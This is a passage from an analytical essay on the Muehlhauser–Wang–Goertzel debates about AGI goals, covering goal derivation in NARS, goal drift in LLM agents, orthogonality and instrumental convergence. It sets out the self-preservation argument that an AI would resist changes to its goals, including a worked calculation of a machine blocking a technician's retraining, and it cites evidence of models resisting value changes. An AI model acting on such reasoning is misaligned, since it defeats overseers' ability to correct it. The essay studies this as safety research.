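The Institute, by then renamed MIRI, later worked on this gap. Its researchers devised an algorithm called logical induction, which assigns probabilities to statements it hasn't yet proved and keeps revising them. They replaced de Finetti's condition with a weaker one: no betting strategy that runs in a reasonable amount of time can win unlimited money from the algorithm while risking only a limited amount. In the long run, the algorithm's probabilities approach ones that obey all the laws of probability. This partly answers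 Goertzel by showing that an argument from bets can apply to reasoners who aren't omniscient. But the guarantee concerns the long run and doesn't identify the best method for a robot that has ten seconds to answer.

MIRI's researchers also studied what they called embedded agency. AIXI chooses its actions from outside its environment, whereas a real machine is part of the world it is thinking about. A real machine can't contain a complete model of a world that includes itself, and its thinking uses time and energy in that world. Much more computing power would not remove these difficulties.

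Goertzel told Muehlhauser that there was no theorem about the best way to reason with very limited resources, and that trusting probability theory under those conditions was an act of faith. The first point is a good one, but "faith" is too strong. Goertzel had no theorem for OpenCog either, and the lack of one doesn't count against approximating the ideal any more than it counts against OpenCog. But without a theorem, Muehlhauser loses his reason for giving probability theory a special status. Bayesian methods are then one promising family among several, and should be judged by how well they work on real machines.

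Goertzel used them himself in OpenCog, and he told Muehlhauser that he liked probabilistic reasoning but didn't venerate it. In 2013 he presented a paper in Beijing with the claim in its title that probability theory "ensues from assumptions of approximate consistency". IEET's *Aspects of Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), a summary of an interview about the paper, describes probability theory as a key tool for building advanced, rational AGI. If rough consistency is enough to justify something close to probability theory, his objection to Cox undermines less of Muehlhauser's ideal than it seemed to in 2012.

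### Wang's objection

Models of bounded rationality either weaken the conditions of perfect rationality or reject them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* notes. Muehlhauser favored the first approach and Wang the second. Wang considered perfect rationality the wrong guide for limited minds, while Goertzel complained that nobody had shown it to be a good one.

Wang and Hammer set out this position in detail in *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI* (2015). They identified four assumptions in decision theory and in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns to collect reward.

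| What the traditional models assume | Why Wang and Hammer reject it | What NARS does |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks the best action from a complete list | Often the hard part is thinking of the options | Considers possible subgoals one at a time as it comes up with them |
| It has a probability for every result of each action | Actions have unforeseen results, and beliefs may conflict | Uses beliefs that describe only some aspects of a situation |
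| One function gives the value of every state | Goals conflict and change | Works out how desirable something is from the goals it has considered so far |
| It can afford the calculation | Time limits vary and may be unknown in advance | Considers as much as it can before it has to act |

In NARS, the desirability of an event has a frequency and a confidence, just as a belief does. The evidence is the event's known consequences, which count as positive if they are good for the system's goals. Suppose a delivery robot running NARS is evaluating whether to go to its charging dock. It first considers its battery and finds four consequences, all good. The desirability of going now has a frequency of 4/4 = 1 and a confidence of 4/5 = 0.8. It then considers a parcel that is due by noon and finds twelve consequences, all bad. Pooling all sixteen consequences gives a frequency of 4/16 = 0.25 and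 a confidence of 16/17, or 0.94, and the robot decides not to go.

If the system had been forced to act after thinking only about its battery, it would have gone to the dock. The system contains no "true" value of going there that a better calculation would have revealed. Wang and Hammer wrote that the system constructs its overall desires as it goes, and that these depend on the context.

They concluded that the traditional models are not ideals for an AGI to approximate, because deciding with enough resources and deciding without them are different problems. For example, someone looking for a lost key with unlimited time can search every room in any order, but someone with five minutes mainly has to decide where not to look. If the hurried searcher follows the first five minutes of an exhaustive search that happens to begin in the attic, they probably won't find the key. Attention and forgetting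 matter only to the hurried searcher, so we can't learn about them by studying the one with unlimited time.

Muehlhauser could answer that decision theory handles this case. Search time counts against a plan, so the searcher should start in the kitchen if the key is most likely to be there. That is true, but estimating the probabilities and comparing the plans also takes time. The searcher could first calculate whether that work is worthwhile, but this calculation would take time too, and so on. At some point the searcher has to stop calculating and rely on a habit or a hunch. Decision theory can be used to assess the habit afterwards, but a searcher in a hurry can't use it to justify every step.

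Wang and Hammer overstated the difference in one respect when they wrote that reinforcement learning produces fixed algorithms that can't cope with varying time pressure. A fixed algorithm can cope with it. Many chess programs, for example, approximate an ideal search by looking one move deeper at a time, and play the best move they have found when their time runs out.

Wang and Hammer also acknowledged that NARS can reproduce the traditional method as a special case. If it has a complete list of actions and can take only one, it will choose the same action as the traditional model. Muehlhauser could take this as evidence that the two theories agree wherever there is enough knowledge and time. Wang could reply that agreement in easy cases is no evidence about the hard ones, where intelligence is needed. Only a comparison on hard cases could decide between them. Wang and Hammer offered NARS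 as proof that another kind of model is feasible, but they did not compare it with a program that approximates decision theory.

### What "approximate" means

In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, Wang denied that NARS approximates AIXI, while Muehlhauser counted both as possible kinds of AGI. They can both be right, because Wang was talking about how a system works and Muehlhauser was talking about what it achieves.

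A hypothetical hospital robot has ten seconds to choose a route for urgent medicine. A perfect calculation would take an hour and lead to a result worth 100. Three programmers try to get the best result they can in ten seconds.

| Program | Average result |
|---|---|
| Runs the perfect calculation for ten seconds and takes the best route found | 40 |
| Follows the blue line on the floor | 85 |
| Follows the nearest nurse | 85 |

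The first program works most like the ideal but gets the worst results. The other two both get 85 per cent of the ideal result but have little else in common. One robot stops if someone parks a trolley across the blue line, while the other may follow a nurse to the canteen. Their scores are therefore almost no help in predicting how they will fail.

AI researchers have a standard for such cases called bounded optimality. Instead of asking which action is best, one asks which program would do best if it ran on a particular machine in a particular environment:

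best program = the p in C with the highest expected utility when the machine runs p

Here C is the set of programs the machine can run. A program's expected utility includes the consequences of its being slow, forgetful or wrong. The machine avoids an endless calculation about whether to calculate because its designer works out which program is best, or natural selection finds a good one by trial and error.

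The best program depends on how much computing power the machine has. If the machine can hardly compute, the best program may repeat one action forever. With a little more power it can react to what it senses, and with more still it can learn, plan and examine its own reasoning. A full calculation of expected utility requires far more power than any of these. If an agent can have 10 different sensations and take 10 different actions at each of 10 steps, the straightforward method takes around 10^21 operations. A computer that performs a billion operations per second would need over 30,000 years.

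Bounded optimality supports part of what each man said. It keeps utilities and probabilities, as Muehlhauser wanted, but uses them to judge the program, which need not contain them. The best program for a small machine in a changing world could in principle look like NARS or OpenCog. Nobody has shown that it does, and finding the best program for a realistic machine and world is usually much too hard.

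The standard also requires us to say whose utility counts. The hospital's programmers would use the hospital's. A robot can serve the hospital well without having settled preferences of its own or a goal that it pursues in every situation. The Institute was worried about a machine that effectively pursues its own preferences. So even if every capable machine were close to optimal by its designer's standard, it might not be a maximizer of the kind the Institute feared.

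The Institute's concern didn't depend on an AI being an exact expected-utility maximizer. Omohundro predicted that self-improving systems would use resources efficiently, protect themselves, acquire more resources and look for creative ways to reach their goals. A rough planner with a few contradictory preferences could do all of this. To acquire resources, for example, it only has to notice that another computer would help and be able to get one.

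Muehlhauser tried to avoid the word "intelligence" by asking Goertzel to think about a machine with enormous optimization power. In April 2012 Goertzel replied that calling a superhuman mind an "optimization power" was like a dog calling a human an "eating and mating power". A dog could explain some human behaviour that way, but the explanation would leave out most of what people do, and Goertzel expected the concept of optimization to leave out most of what a superhuman mind does.

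He was probably right that the description would be incomplete, though it might still include what matters most for safety. A sheep that thought of humans only in terms of their power to eat would know nothing about music or mathematics, but it would understand why it should be careful around them. Its theory would be wrong if those particular humans were vegetarians, and to find that out it would have to learn what they wanted.

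## Whether an intelligent system keeps its original goals

Learning a machine's goals is useful only if the machine will keep them. Muehlhauser thought an advanced AGI would, and on 19 April 2012 he told Wang that it would have a reason to preserve its final goals however much its instrumental goals changed. They ended their exchange the next day, and Wang never answered this argument directly. His theory of goals contains an answer, but it works better against some versions of the argument than others.

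### A reason to resist change

Muehlhauser took the argument from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom argued that an agent is more likely to act on its present final goals in the future if it still has them then, so it has a reason now to prevent anyone from altering them. Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008) had already predicted that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. Wang and Goertzel were two of the three editors of the volume in which Omohundro's paper appeared.

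Suppose the machine that cares only about digits of pi expects to calculate 100 million a year for ten years. A technician plans to switch its goal to weather forecasting after the first year. The machine expects to calculate a billion digits if it keeps its goal and 100 million if it doesn't. After the switch, it would pursue weather forecasts just as single-mindedly, but this doesn't count in favour of switching, because the machine compares the two options beforehand, using a utility function that gives forecasts no value.

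If blocking the technician would use up computing worth 50, whether or not the attempt worked, the machine would expect 950 from success and 50 from failure. With a probability p of success, the attempt is worth

950p + 50(1 − p) = 50 + 900p

which is more than 100 whenever p is above 1/18, or about 6 per cent. So the machine has a reason to try even if it will probably fail.

This calculation depends on several things that not every intelligent system has. The machine needs a final goal that it can use to compare futures, including futures in which it behaves differently. It has to predict the change and the resulting loss of digits. It also needs a way to prevent the change that would sacrifice fewer digits than it expects to lose otherwise. Finally, its goal has to extend beyond the change, since a machine whose goal covered only this year's digits would lose nothing by becoming a weather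 forecaster next year.

Bostrom called an agent's reason to keep its goals instrumental, and other reasons can outweigh it. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or change its goals because others want it to. It might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. People also willingly change their goals, for example when they decide to have a child they expect to value for its own sake, though they don't particularly like children yet.

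Bostrom's remaining exception concerns the resources needed to store and process goals. Suppose a robot has a rule about what to protect in an earthquake, and keeping the rule uses 2 units of resources a year. If the rule has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mattering in any year, and would then save 500 units, it saves only 0.5 units a year on average. By its own standards, the robot should delete the rule. Bostrom treated this as a special case, but for Wang a shortage of resources is normal for every intelligent system.

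### How NARS derives a goal

Wang's account of goals in *The self-organization of goals* begins with tasks that people give the system rather than with a utility function.

1. NARS receives a goal from outside, which Wang called an original goal. Every other goal it has is a derived goal, which it produces itself.
2. While working on a goal A, NARS selects a belief that bears on it. If the belief is that achieving B leads to A, at least to some extent, NARS derives B as a possible goal.
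3. NARS doesn't act on B immediately, because doing so might ruin something more important. It first uses the derivation as evidence about how desirable B is, and pools this with evidence from its other goals.
4. If B turns out to be desirable enough, NARS starts to pursue it. *Goal and Operation*, a set of notes on the system, identifies this as the point where NARS needs a yes-or-no decision, although desirability itself comes in degrees.
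5. NARS then treats B as a goal in its own right. It doesn't permanently maintain the link between B and A.

In NARS, a derived goal can continue after the system has achieved, abandoned or set aside the goal it came from, unlike a subroutine in a conventional program, which stops when the routine that called it does. Wang's reasons were that keeping track of every derivation would take too much memory and time, and that a derived goal may still serve other goals or become useful again.

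As a result, a means can become an end, and pursuing it can even prevent the system from achieving its original goal. Wang called this "goal alienation". He was extending the psychologist Gordon Allport's 1937 account of the "functional autonomy" of human motives. Wang thought it explained why people play games and enjoy music for their own sake, and why many high achievers enjoy their work more than the money or fame it brings. He concluded that a ban on goal alienation would also ban intelligence.

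### The robot and the dead dock

In an example based on Wang's account, though not his own, a robot running NARS has the original goal of staying charged. It has learned that a dock beside the lift charges its battery, so it derives the goal of being at the dock whenever its battery runs low. Later an electrician disconnects the dock and installs a charging pad in the kitchen.

Suppose each derivation counts as one piece of evidence that being at the dock is desirable. (A real derivation would usually count for less.) To decide whether to pursue something, NARS combines the frequency f and confidence c of its desirability into one number:

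d = c × (f − 0.5) + 0.5

The system pursues the goal if d is above a threshold, here 0.8. After 19 derivations, all the evidence is positive, so f is 1, c is 19/20 = 0.95, and d is 0.975.

The electrician now tells the robot that the dock no longer works. The robot revises its belief about the dock and stops deriving the goal of being there from the goal of staying charged. But the 19 earlier pieces of evidence remain, because nothing connects them to the belief that produced them. The robot therefore keeps going to the dock. If each useless trip delays a parcel and so counts as one piece of negative evidence, the goal fades like this:

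| Useless trips | Positive / total evidence | Frequency | Confidence | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 / 19 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 19 / 21 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 19 / 23 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 19 / 24 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The robot gives up after the fifth trip. If it had derived the goal 99 times before the electrician came, it would have needed 25 useless trips to give up. It could easily have run out of power beside the dead dock before then, and pursuing the derived goal would have kept it from achieving the original one.

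Most of this agrees with Wang's text. He wrote that NARS processes a derived goal independently of its parent, and that their logical relation can become "merely historical". He was discussing parent goals that are no longer active rather than a revised belief about the means, but the effect should be the same because NARS doesn't maintain the link in either case. He also expected useless goals to fade, since NARS penalizes goals that use up effort and deletes those with low priority. The number of trips is less certain. A version of NARS that discounted old evidence would stop sooner. One that found parcels waiting at the dock might never stop, because its deliveries would give it a new reason to go there.

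Muehlhauser could say that the robot is making a mistake, which a more intelligent robot would correct. Remembering why it goes to the dock would take very little memory. Wang would reply that a mind has thousands of derived goals, many of them several steps removed from anything it was told to do, and can't keep checking them all. But it doesn't have to check them all. Once a day the robot could test whether the ten goals it spends the most time on still serve its original ones. This would be compatible with insufficient knowledge and resources, and would probably catch the dead dock on the first evening. Some goal alienation may be inevitable, then, but how much depends on the design.

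Wang considered a stricter remedy, letting the system derive only goals it could prove consistent with its original ones. He rejected it because the result would be an ordinary computer that did exactly what people told it to do. This is a good objection to demanding proof for every goal, but not to the daily check.

### Original goals and final goals

A reader of Muehlhauser and Wang's dialogue complained in 2012 that Wang never distinguished instrumental from ultimate goals, and suggested that this had caused the confusion between the two men. In an update on 23 April, the reader added that Wang did distinguish original from derived goals, though this didn't seem quite the same distinction.

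A system's original goals can differ from its final goals, because "original" describes where a goal came from and "final" describes why the system pursues it. The robot's goals would illustrate this difference if somebody mending a chair asked it to fetch a screwdriver.

| Goal | Where it came from | Why the robot pursues it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay charged | Original | For its own sake |
| Be at the dock, while the dock works | Derived | To stay charged |
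| Be at the dock, after the robot learns that it is dead | Derived | For its own sake, in effect |
| Fetch the screwdriver | Original | Because somebody asked, though it is only a means for that person |

In NARS, every goal that comes from outside the system is original, whether it is a brief errand or an instruction never to hurt anyone. Wang's original goals resemble Muehlhauser's final goals because the system doesn't pursue them for the sake of another goal. But unlike final goals, they don't remain the standard for judging everything else the system does.

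Derived goals can take up most of a robot's time even when each has a lower priority than the original goal. Suppose the original goal, staying charged, has a priority of 0.6, and the robot also has 20 derived goals with a priority of 0.3 each. If time is divided in proportion to priority, the original goal gets 0.6 / (0.6 + 20 × 0.3), or about 9 per cent, although it has twice the priority of any other. Wang said that the dominant goals at any moment need not be the original ones, and he did not exempt original goals from deletion when their priority falls. A designer could keep the goal strong by having the battery sensor, which is outside the reasoning process, enter it again every minute, much as hunger returns in animals.

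So the charge of confusion is only partly fair. Wang's repeated point that goals change with experience didn't answer Muehlhauser, who accepted it for instrumental goals. But Wang had a coherent reason not to rely on Muehlhauser's distinction. Calling a goal instrumental implies that the system will drop it once it no longer serves its purpose, and NARS doesn't reliably drop such goals. Unless something checks or refreshes its goals, NARS can start with the ones its designers chose and later spend most of its time on others.

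The argument for goal preservation still partly applies to NARS. The robot could come to believe that it will run out of power if it loses the goal of staying charged. From this belief and its original goal, it could derive the new goal of keeping the original one. *Goal and Operation* describes mental operations through which NARS can influence its own reasoning, so the robot might be able to act on this new goal. However, like any derived goal, it would have to compete for time, and NARS might delete it. The robot could therefore have the motive that Muehlhauser described and still lose its original goals.

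Wang returned to the subject in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012), which cites both Omohundro's paper and Bostrom's. A LessWrong post, *[link] Pei Wang*, reproduced part of its discussion section. Yudkowsky had written that an AI might remain "knowably stable in its goals" through many changes to itself. Wang objected that only a system with axioms and unlimited resources could know the consequences of its actions accurately. This is a strong objection to certainty about a system's behaviour in the world, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky's hope, because he wanted to prove things only about the AI's own reasoning.

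A reader of the post asked whether Wang thought that goal derivation necessarily produces inconsistencies, or that inconsistencies are desirable. Wang seems to have believed both to some extent. In his view, limited systems can't avoid conflicting goals, and goal alienation produces much of what we admire in people. But admiration for musicians and mathematicians isn't evidence that a machine's alienated goals will be admirable. Wang acknowledged that evil consequences could follow even if a system derived all its goals from benign ones.

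### Goertzel's drift and GOLEM

Goertzel expected goals to drift for a different reason. He thought every real mind relies on implicit processes, and that these would make its goals drift. He applied this argument to the machine that calculates pi in April 2012, when he and Muehlhauser disagreed over whether anyone could build a superintelligence with such a goal. Goertzel thought contact with the real world would very likely subvert the goal and leave the machine with a "less idiotic" one. Muehlhauser replied that he was confused about why an intelligent system would judge its final goal stupid and change it, especially when it had a reason to preserve it.

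If a machine's implicit processes have tendencies of their own, its goals may drift even if it never judges them stupid, so Muehlhauser's reply doesn't rule drift out. But this gives no reason to accept Goertzel's other claim, that the new goals would be more sensible. A machine that calculates pi could just as well drift to calculating the square root of two, and one that protects people could drift to a worse goal, such as merely counting them.

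In *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (2008), Goertzel had already described another kind of drift, in which an AGI tries to keep its goals but unintentionally changes them by revising its own code. Suppose each revision has a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving the goals intact. If the risks are independent and nothing repairs the damage, the chance that the goals survive 1,000 revisions is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. To raise this to 99 per cent, the machine would have to cut the risk per revision to about one in 100,000.

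Omohundro and Bostrom argue that the machine would have a motive to be that careful, but their argument doesn't show that it can be. In the Institute's own research programme, Yudkowsky wanted a proof that an AI would preserve its goal as it modified itself, which suggests he didn't think wanting to keep a goal was enough.

In March 2010, Goertzel sketched a design that he thought might have such a proof. He called a system "steadfast" if it pursues the same goals over a long period. A friend had joked that a self-modifying AGI needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and keep reminding it of its goals, and *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010) takes its title from the joke. The parent in the design is a goal evaluator, which is separate from the rest of the system and scores possible futures by how well they fulfil the goal. The other parts work together like this:

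- A searcher looks for new programs that the system could run.
- A predictor estimates what would happen if the system ran each of them.
- A tester checks how well different predictors would have done on the system's recorded history.
- A metaprogram chooses the program with the highest expected score. It also looks for better searchers and predictors.

The system can become far more intelligent by replacing its searcher, its predictor and the program that governs its actions, but its tester and metaprogram are fixed. Its goal includes keeping this arrangement, so the evaluator gives a low score to any future in which the system has dismantled it.

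Suppose a household robot with this design is choosing between two new programs. The first would do housework worth 80. The second would do housework worth 95 but has a 30 per cent chance of damaging the goal evaluator, an outcome the evaluator scores as 0. The second program's expected score is 0.7 × 95 = 66.5, so the robot chooses the first. It accepts less valuable housework in order to protect its goal, as Muehlhauser would have predicted, but only because its designers made the goal explicit and kept the evaluator out of its reach.

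Goertzel conjectured that such a system would provably keep its architecture if the evaluator worked correctly and nobody tampered with the hardware. He put the proof aside partway through. In *GOLEM*, Goertzel (2014) presented the Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-Architecture, a design with the same purpose. He gave an "informal but careful" argument that it might keep its initial goals while radically improving its intelligence, and said that it could be wrapped around many different AGI systems.

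Any design of this kind would require a lot of computation, because the system has to predict and score the futures that each candidate program might lead to. This sort of calculation made Goertzel doubt that explicit goals could run a whole mind. In 2010 he called his approach "not extraordinarily impractical", because OpenCog could provide the first searcher and predictor and use shortcuts. But he told a commenter that it was unclear how much one would have to assume about the shortcuts to prove anything interesting. The shortcuts that make the system practical could therefore weaken the guarantee that was the reason for building it.

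Goertzel thought that preserving a formally defined goal was probably not very hard if the system could modify only parts of itself. He expected it to be harder to update the goal as the world changed while keeping its original spirit. For example, a robot whose goal is to keep the post room tidy needs a new interpretation of that goal when the office stops receiving letters. Something has to judge whether the new version is faithful to the old one, and another evaluator would need a goal of its own. He suggested that people might have to fill this role, but expected their own wishes to change as they dealt with the machine. He later considered controlled change as well as stability in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024).

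In 2012 he therefore thought that designers could probably build an intelligent system that kept its original goals, but that the more natural designs would drift away from theirs.

### Goal drift in language-model agents

Researchers have since measured goal drift in agents built on large language models. These agents get a goal as text and pursue it over many steps using software tools. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, an agent's standing instructions, set a goal such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The researchers then used messages and news articles to press the agent to pursue profit, but never ordered it to change its goal.

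They scored drift from 0 to 1 by comparing each agent with a version of itself that faced no pressure. An agent scored 0.2 if it invested 60 per cent of the budget in line with its goal and the version without pressure invested 80 per cent. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to reduce emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profit. A more emphatic prompt reduced drift considerably.

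Another of their experiments resembles the case of the dead dock. The agent had to pursue profit temporarily so that it could reduce emissions later, and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made investments that counted as drift, although in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell a few of the stocks it should have sold. Across the models, agents generally drifted more by failing to sell stocks than by buying the wrong ones.

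To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one long message that repeated a single token, the unit of text a language model processes. Drift mostly fell well below its earlier level, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they filled the phase with examples of the agent giving meaningless replies, drift increased with the number of examples. This suggests the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

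Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models and a stronger prompt in *Inherited Goal Drift*. All the models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps except GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison. They then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder test, where the models took over after a 32-step temporary phase and ten further steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Many of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell what the previous agent had bought.

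Some of this may have been misunderstanding, since GPT-5 mini did much better when the prompt stated explicitly that the whole budget, including existing stocks, had to serve the goal. Each trading experiment was also run only ten times, and preliminary results from a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

These agents fit neither of the models that Muehlhauser and Wang argued about. An agent that keeps pursuing profit after the temporary phase resembles the robot at the dead dock, because both pursue a means that no longer serves its purpose. But NARS would persist because it had accumulated evidence that the goal was desirable, whereas the language model seems to continue a pattern in its transcript. If so, restarting it with a clean transcript should remove the drift, while NARS would have to change something it had learned.

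The newer models' steadiness under pressure fits Muehlhauser's expectation that more capable systems will pursue goals more consistently, but it isn't evidence that they protect those goals. Menon and colleagues also changed the system prompt halfway through a run, from maximizing profit to minimizing emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, which looks like goal preservation, but they may not have registered the change. For the models that switched, profit was probably never a final goal in Muehlhauser's sense. Their behaviour fits a more general disposition to follow the current prompt, which doesn't change when the prompt does.

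A fairer test of his argument would threaten goals that a model acquired in training. Arike and colleagues did not study such goals, but they cited a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues as evidence that language models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values when no prompt has told them to.

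## Whether high intelligence can serve any goal

If an AGI will keep its final goals, it matters which goals it could have. Goertzel suspected that a highly intelligent system would not pursue a really stupid goal. In January 2012 he gave Muehlhauser the example of reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse.

### Mickey Mouse

By Goertzel's working definition, a machine that managed this would be very intelligent, because the goal is complex. But he also felt the goal was stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos".

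In his dialogue with Goertzel, Muehlhauser replied that he didn't know what Goertzel meant by calling the goal of making Mickey Mouse shapes "stupid". He argued that making them is the intelligent thing to do for a machine whose utility function favours them. The goal was of course stupid by the standard of Goertzel's own goals, but this had no bearing on a machine with different ones. "Stupid" is usually the opposite of "intelligent", he said, yet a machine could pursue this goal and be intelligent by either man's definition. Goertzel objected that Muehlhauser was asking him to accept Muehlhauser's opinion of what intelligence ultimately is. He predicted that in 100 years the smartest beings on Earth would have a rigorous theory that made Muehlhauser's remark look like rubbish.

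Muehlhauser answered that he had only stipulated a definition of "intelligence", and he restated the question without the word. He asked whether a machine that was vastly better than people at achieving complex goals in complex environments, and that wanted Mickey Mouse shapes, would decide to want something else. He thought this unlikely, because the machine would have a reason to preserve its goal.

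On 10 March Goertzel proposed that a goal is stupid if a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with it after interacting flexibly with the universe and revising its top-level goals in the light of experience. He called this test a first rough stab, and Muehlhauser dropped the subject the next day without discussing the test.

The test turns a feeling about the Cosmos into something researchers could in principle study, but under it a goal counts as stupid just for being rare. If 1,000 such systems ended up with 1,000 different goals, such as restoring the wetlands along a particular river or composing string quartets, any given goal would turn up about once in a thousand times, and all of them would look equally stupid. Goertzel would have to show that the Mickey Mouse goal is much rarer than other goals that are just as specific.

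Goertzel also thought that calculating pi was an idiotic goal for a superintelligence. One reader of the dialogue pointed out that plenty of people with no built-in desire to study pi spend their lives on it. They search its digits for patterns, prove theorems about it and build supercomputers to calculate more of it. These people are intelligent and revise their goals through experience, so an interest in pi does fairly well on Goertzel's test. His claim is easier to defend if he means a system that values nothing except pi, since even the most devoted of these people value other things too.

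A bigger limitation is that the test applies only to systems that are free to revise their goals. Muehlhauser had asked about a machine that already has the goal and a reason to keep it. Somebody could still program a machine with a goal that no free system would choose.

### Possible goals and likely goals

In April the two men turned to Bostrom's 2012 paper. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allowed for a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

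Bostrom deliberately made this a claim about intelligence, not rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit had imagined a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesdays, and who would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no side, because the man could still plan very skilfully to have all his dental work done on Tuesdays. Goertzel could call the Mickey Mouse goal irrational in the same sense, which would give "stupid" a meaning, but the machine would be no worse at achieving that goal.

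Goertzel told Muehlhauser that the orthogonality thesis might well be true, "but who cares about possibility 'in principle'?" He instead proposed an interdependency thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals are "in practice highly and subtly interdependent". He expected the probability of a mind having a given final goal to vary with its level of intelligence.

Both theses can be true. Suppose that engineers build 2,000 machines, and each machine either cares about people or cares only about pi.

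| | Care about people | Care only about pi |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 moderately intelligent machines | 600 | 400 |
| 1,000 highly intelligent machines | 999 | 1 |

Every combination of intelligence and goal occurs, as Bostrom's thesis allows, and the proportions change sharply with intelligence, as Goertzel's thesis predicts. Both theses would still be true if the numbers in the bottom row were reversed, with 999 machines that care only about pi. Goertzel's thesis doesn't specify whether more intelligent machines have better or worse goals.

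*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes two versions of Bostrom's thesis. In the strong version, nearly any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, while in the weak version, each pairing is possible in at least one environment. If Goertzel was right that our world would subvert a goal like calculating pi, the strong version is false, but the weak version could still be true.

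Bostrom's thesis is enough to support a modest claim about the danger of AGI, but a stronger claim needs more. The thesis defeats the argument that a superintelligence would be benevolent just because it was so intelligent. Bostrom himself concluded only that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence would share the values we associate with wisdom. But Muehlhauser told Goertzel that a superhuman AGI would "almost certainly" optimize the world for something other than what people want. For that, he needed to know roughly what the numbers in the bottom row would be, and Bostrom's thesis implies only that neither has to be zero. Muehlhauser supported his claim with a separate premise, that human values are complex and fragile.

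Bostrom did make one claim about likelihood, that a superintelligence valuing only the digits of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one valuing human welfare. Goertzel complained that Bostrom gave no evidence for this. This is a factual disagreement about engineering, and redefining intelligence wouldn't settle it.

### "Efficient" instead of "intelligent"

Bostrom's Oxford colleague Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, tried to defend the orthogonality thesis without arguing about what intelligence is. He thought the word had too many connotations and that "efficiency" would be better, which he explained, citing Wang, as the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. Armstrong used Wang's language for a different idea. He judged an agent by whether it achieves its goals in general situations, whatever its inner workings, whereas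 Wang would call a system intelligent because of the way it adapts, even if it fails.

Armstrong used the substitution to show how much of the opposing view depends on connotations. It sounds plausible that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" designed by humans would accomplish the same task. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because he also replaced "morality" with "task", and beings with one morality can do many different tasks. But the substitution removes the suggestion that a machine must be wise to be good at getting things done.

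He then narrowed the thesis to exclude goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as becoming much less efficient, and goals too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe. For all other goals, he argued that denying the thesis means accepting strange conclusions. Suppose a powerful being threatens to destroy humanity unless people build a highly efficient machine with a certain goal, and gives them a million years and enormous resources. Anyone who thinks no efficient machine could have that goal must believe that people would fail.

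Another of his arguments imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A much simpler program with the goal of calculating digits of pi could ask the Oracle how many digits each of several plans would produce, then carry out the best one. Together, the two would amount to a superintelligence with the goal of calculating pi. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to hold that nobody can build an Oracle, or that it would refuse to answer the program or mislead it. Someone who thinks that high intelligence always brings its own values might accept this, but then a machine's skill at prediction would somehow be unusable for most purposes.

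These arguments make it hard to deny that efficient machines with bizarre goals are possible. They are much less informative about which machines people will build, as Armstrong largely admitted. Real designers will use particular methods to aim for a small range of goals. He wrote that the thesis is mainly a warning to them that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. Goertzel could accept that warning and still think the Mickey Mouse machine wildly improbable.

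Müller and Cannon later argued that the usual case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. When people predict superintelligence, they mean general intelligence, but when they claim that intelligence can serve any goal, they mean only instrumental intelligence, the ability to reason toward whatever goal one has. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument. He is right about the danger, because a machine that plans far better than people could harm them whether or not it is intelligent in some richer sense. But this doesn't settle Goertzel's doubt about whether anybody could create such planning ability without the rest of a mind.

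### Goals that would help with almost anything

A machine whose goal is to produce Mickey Mouse shapes is dangerous mainly because of what it might do to achieve it. In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom claimed that certain things would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. These include preserving its goals, surviving, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

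Even a modest goal can lead a machine to keep using resources. Bostrom imagined a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the last, but the machine has no reason to stop if it gives up nothing it values by checking.

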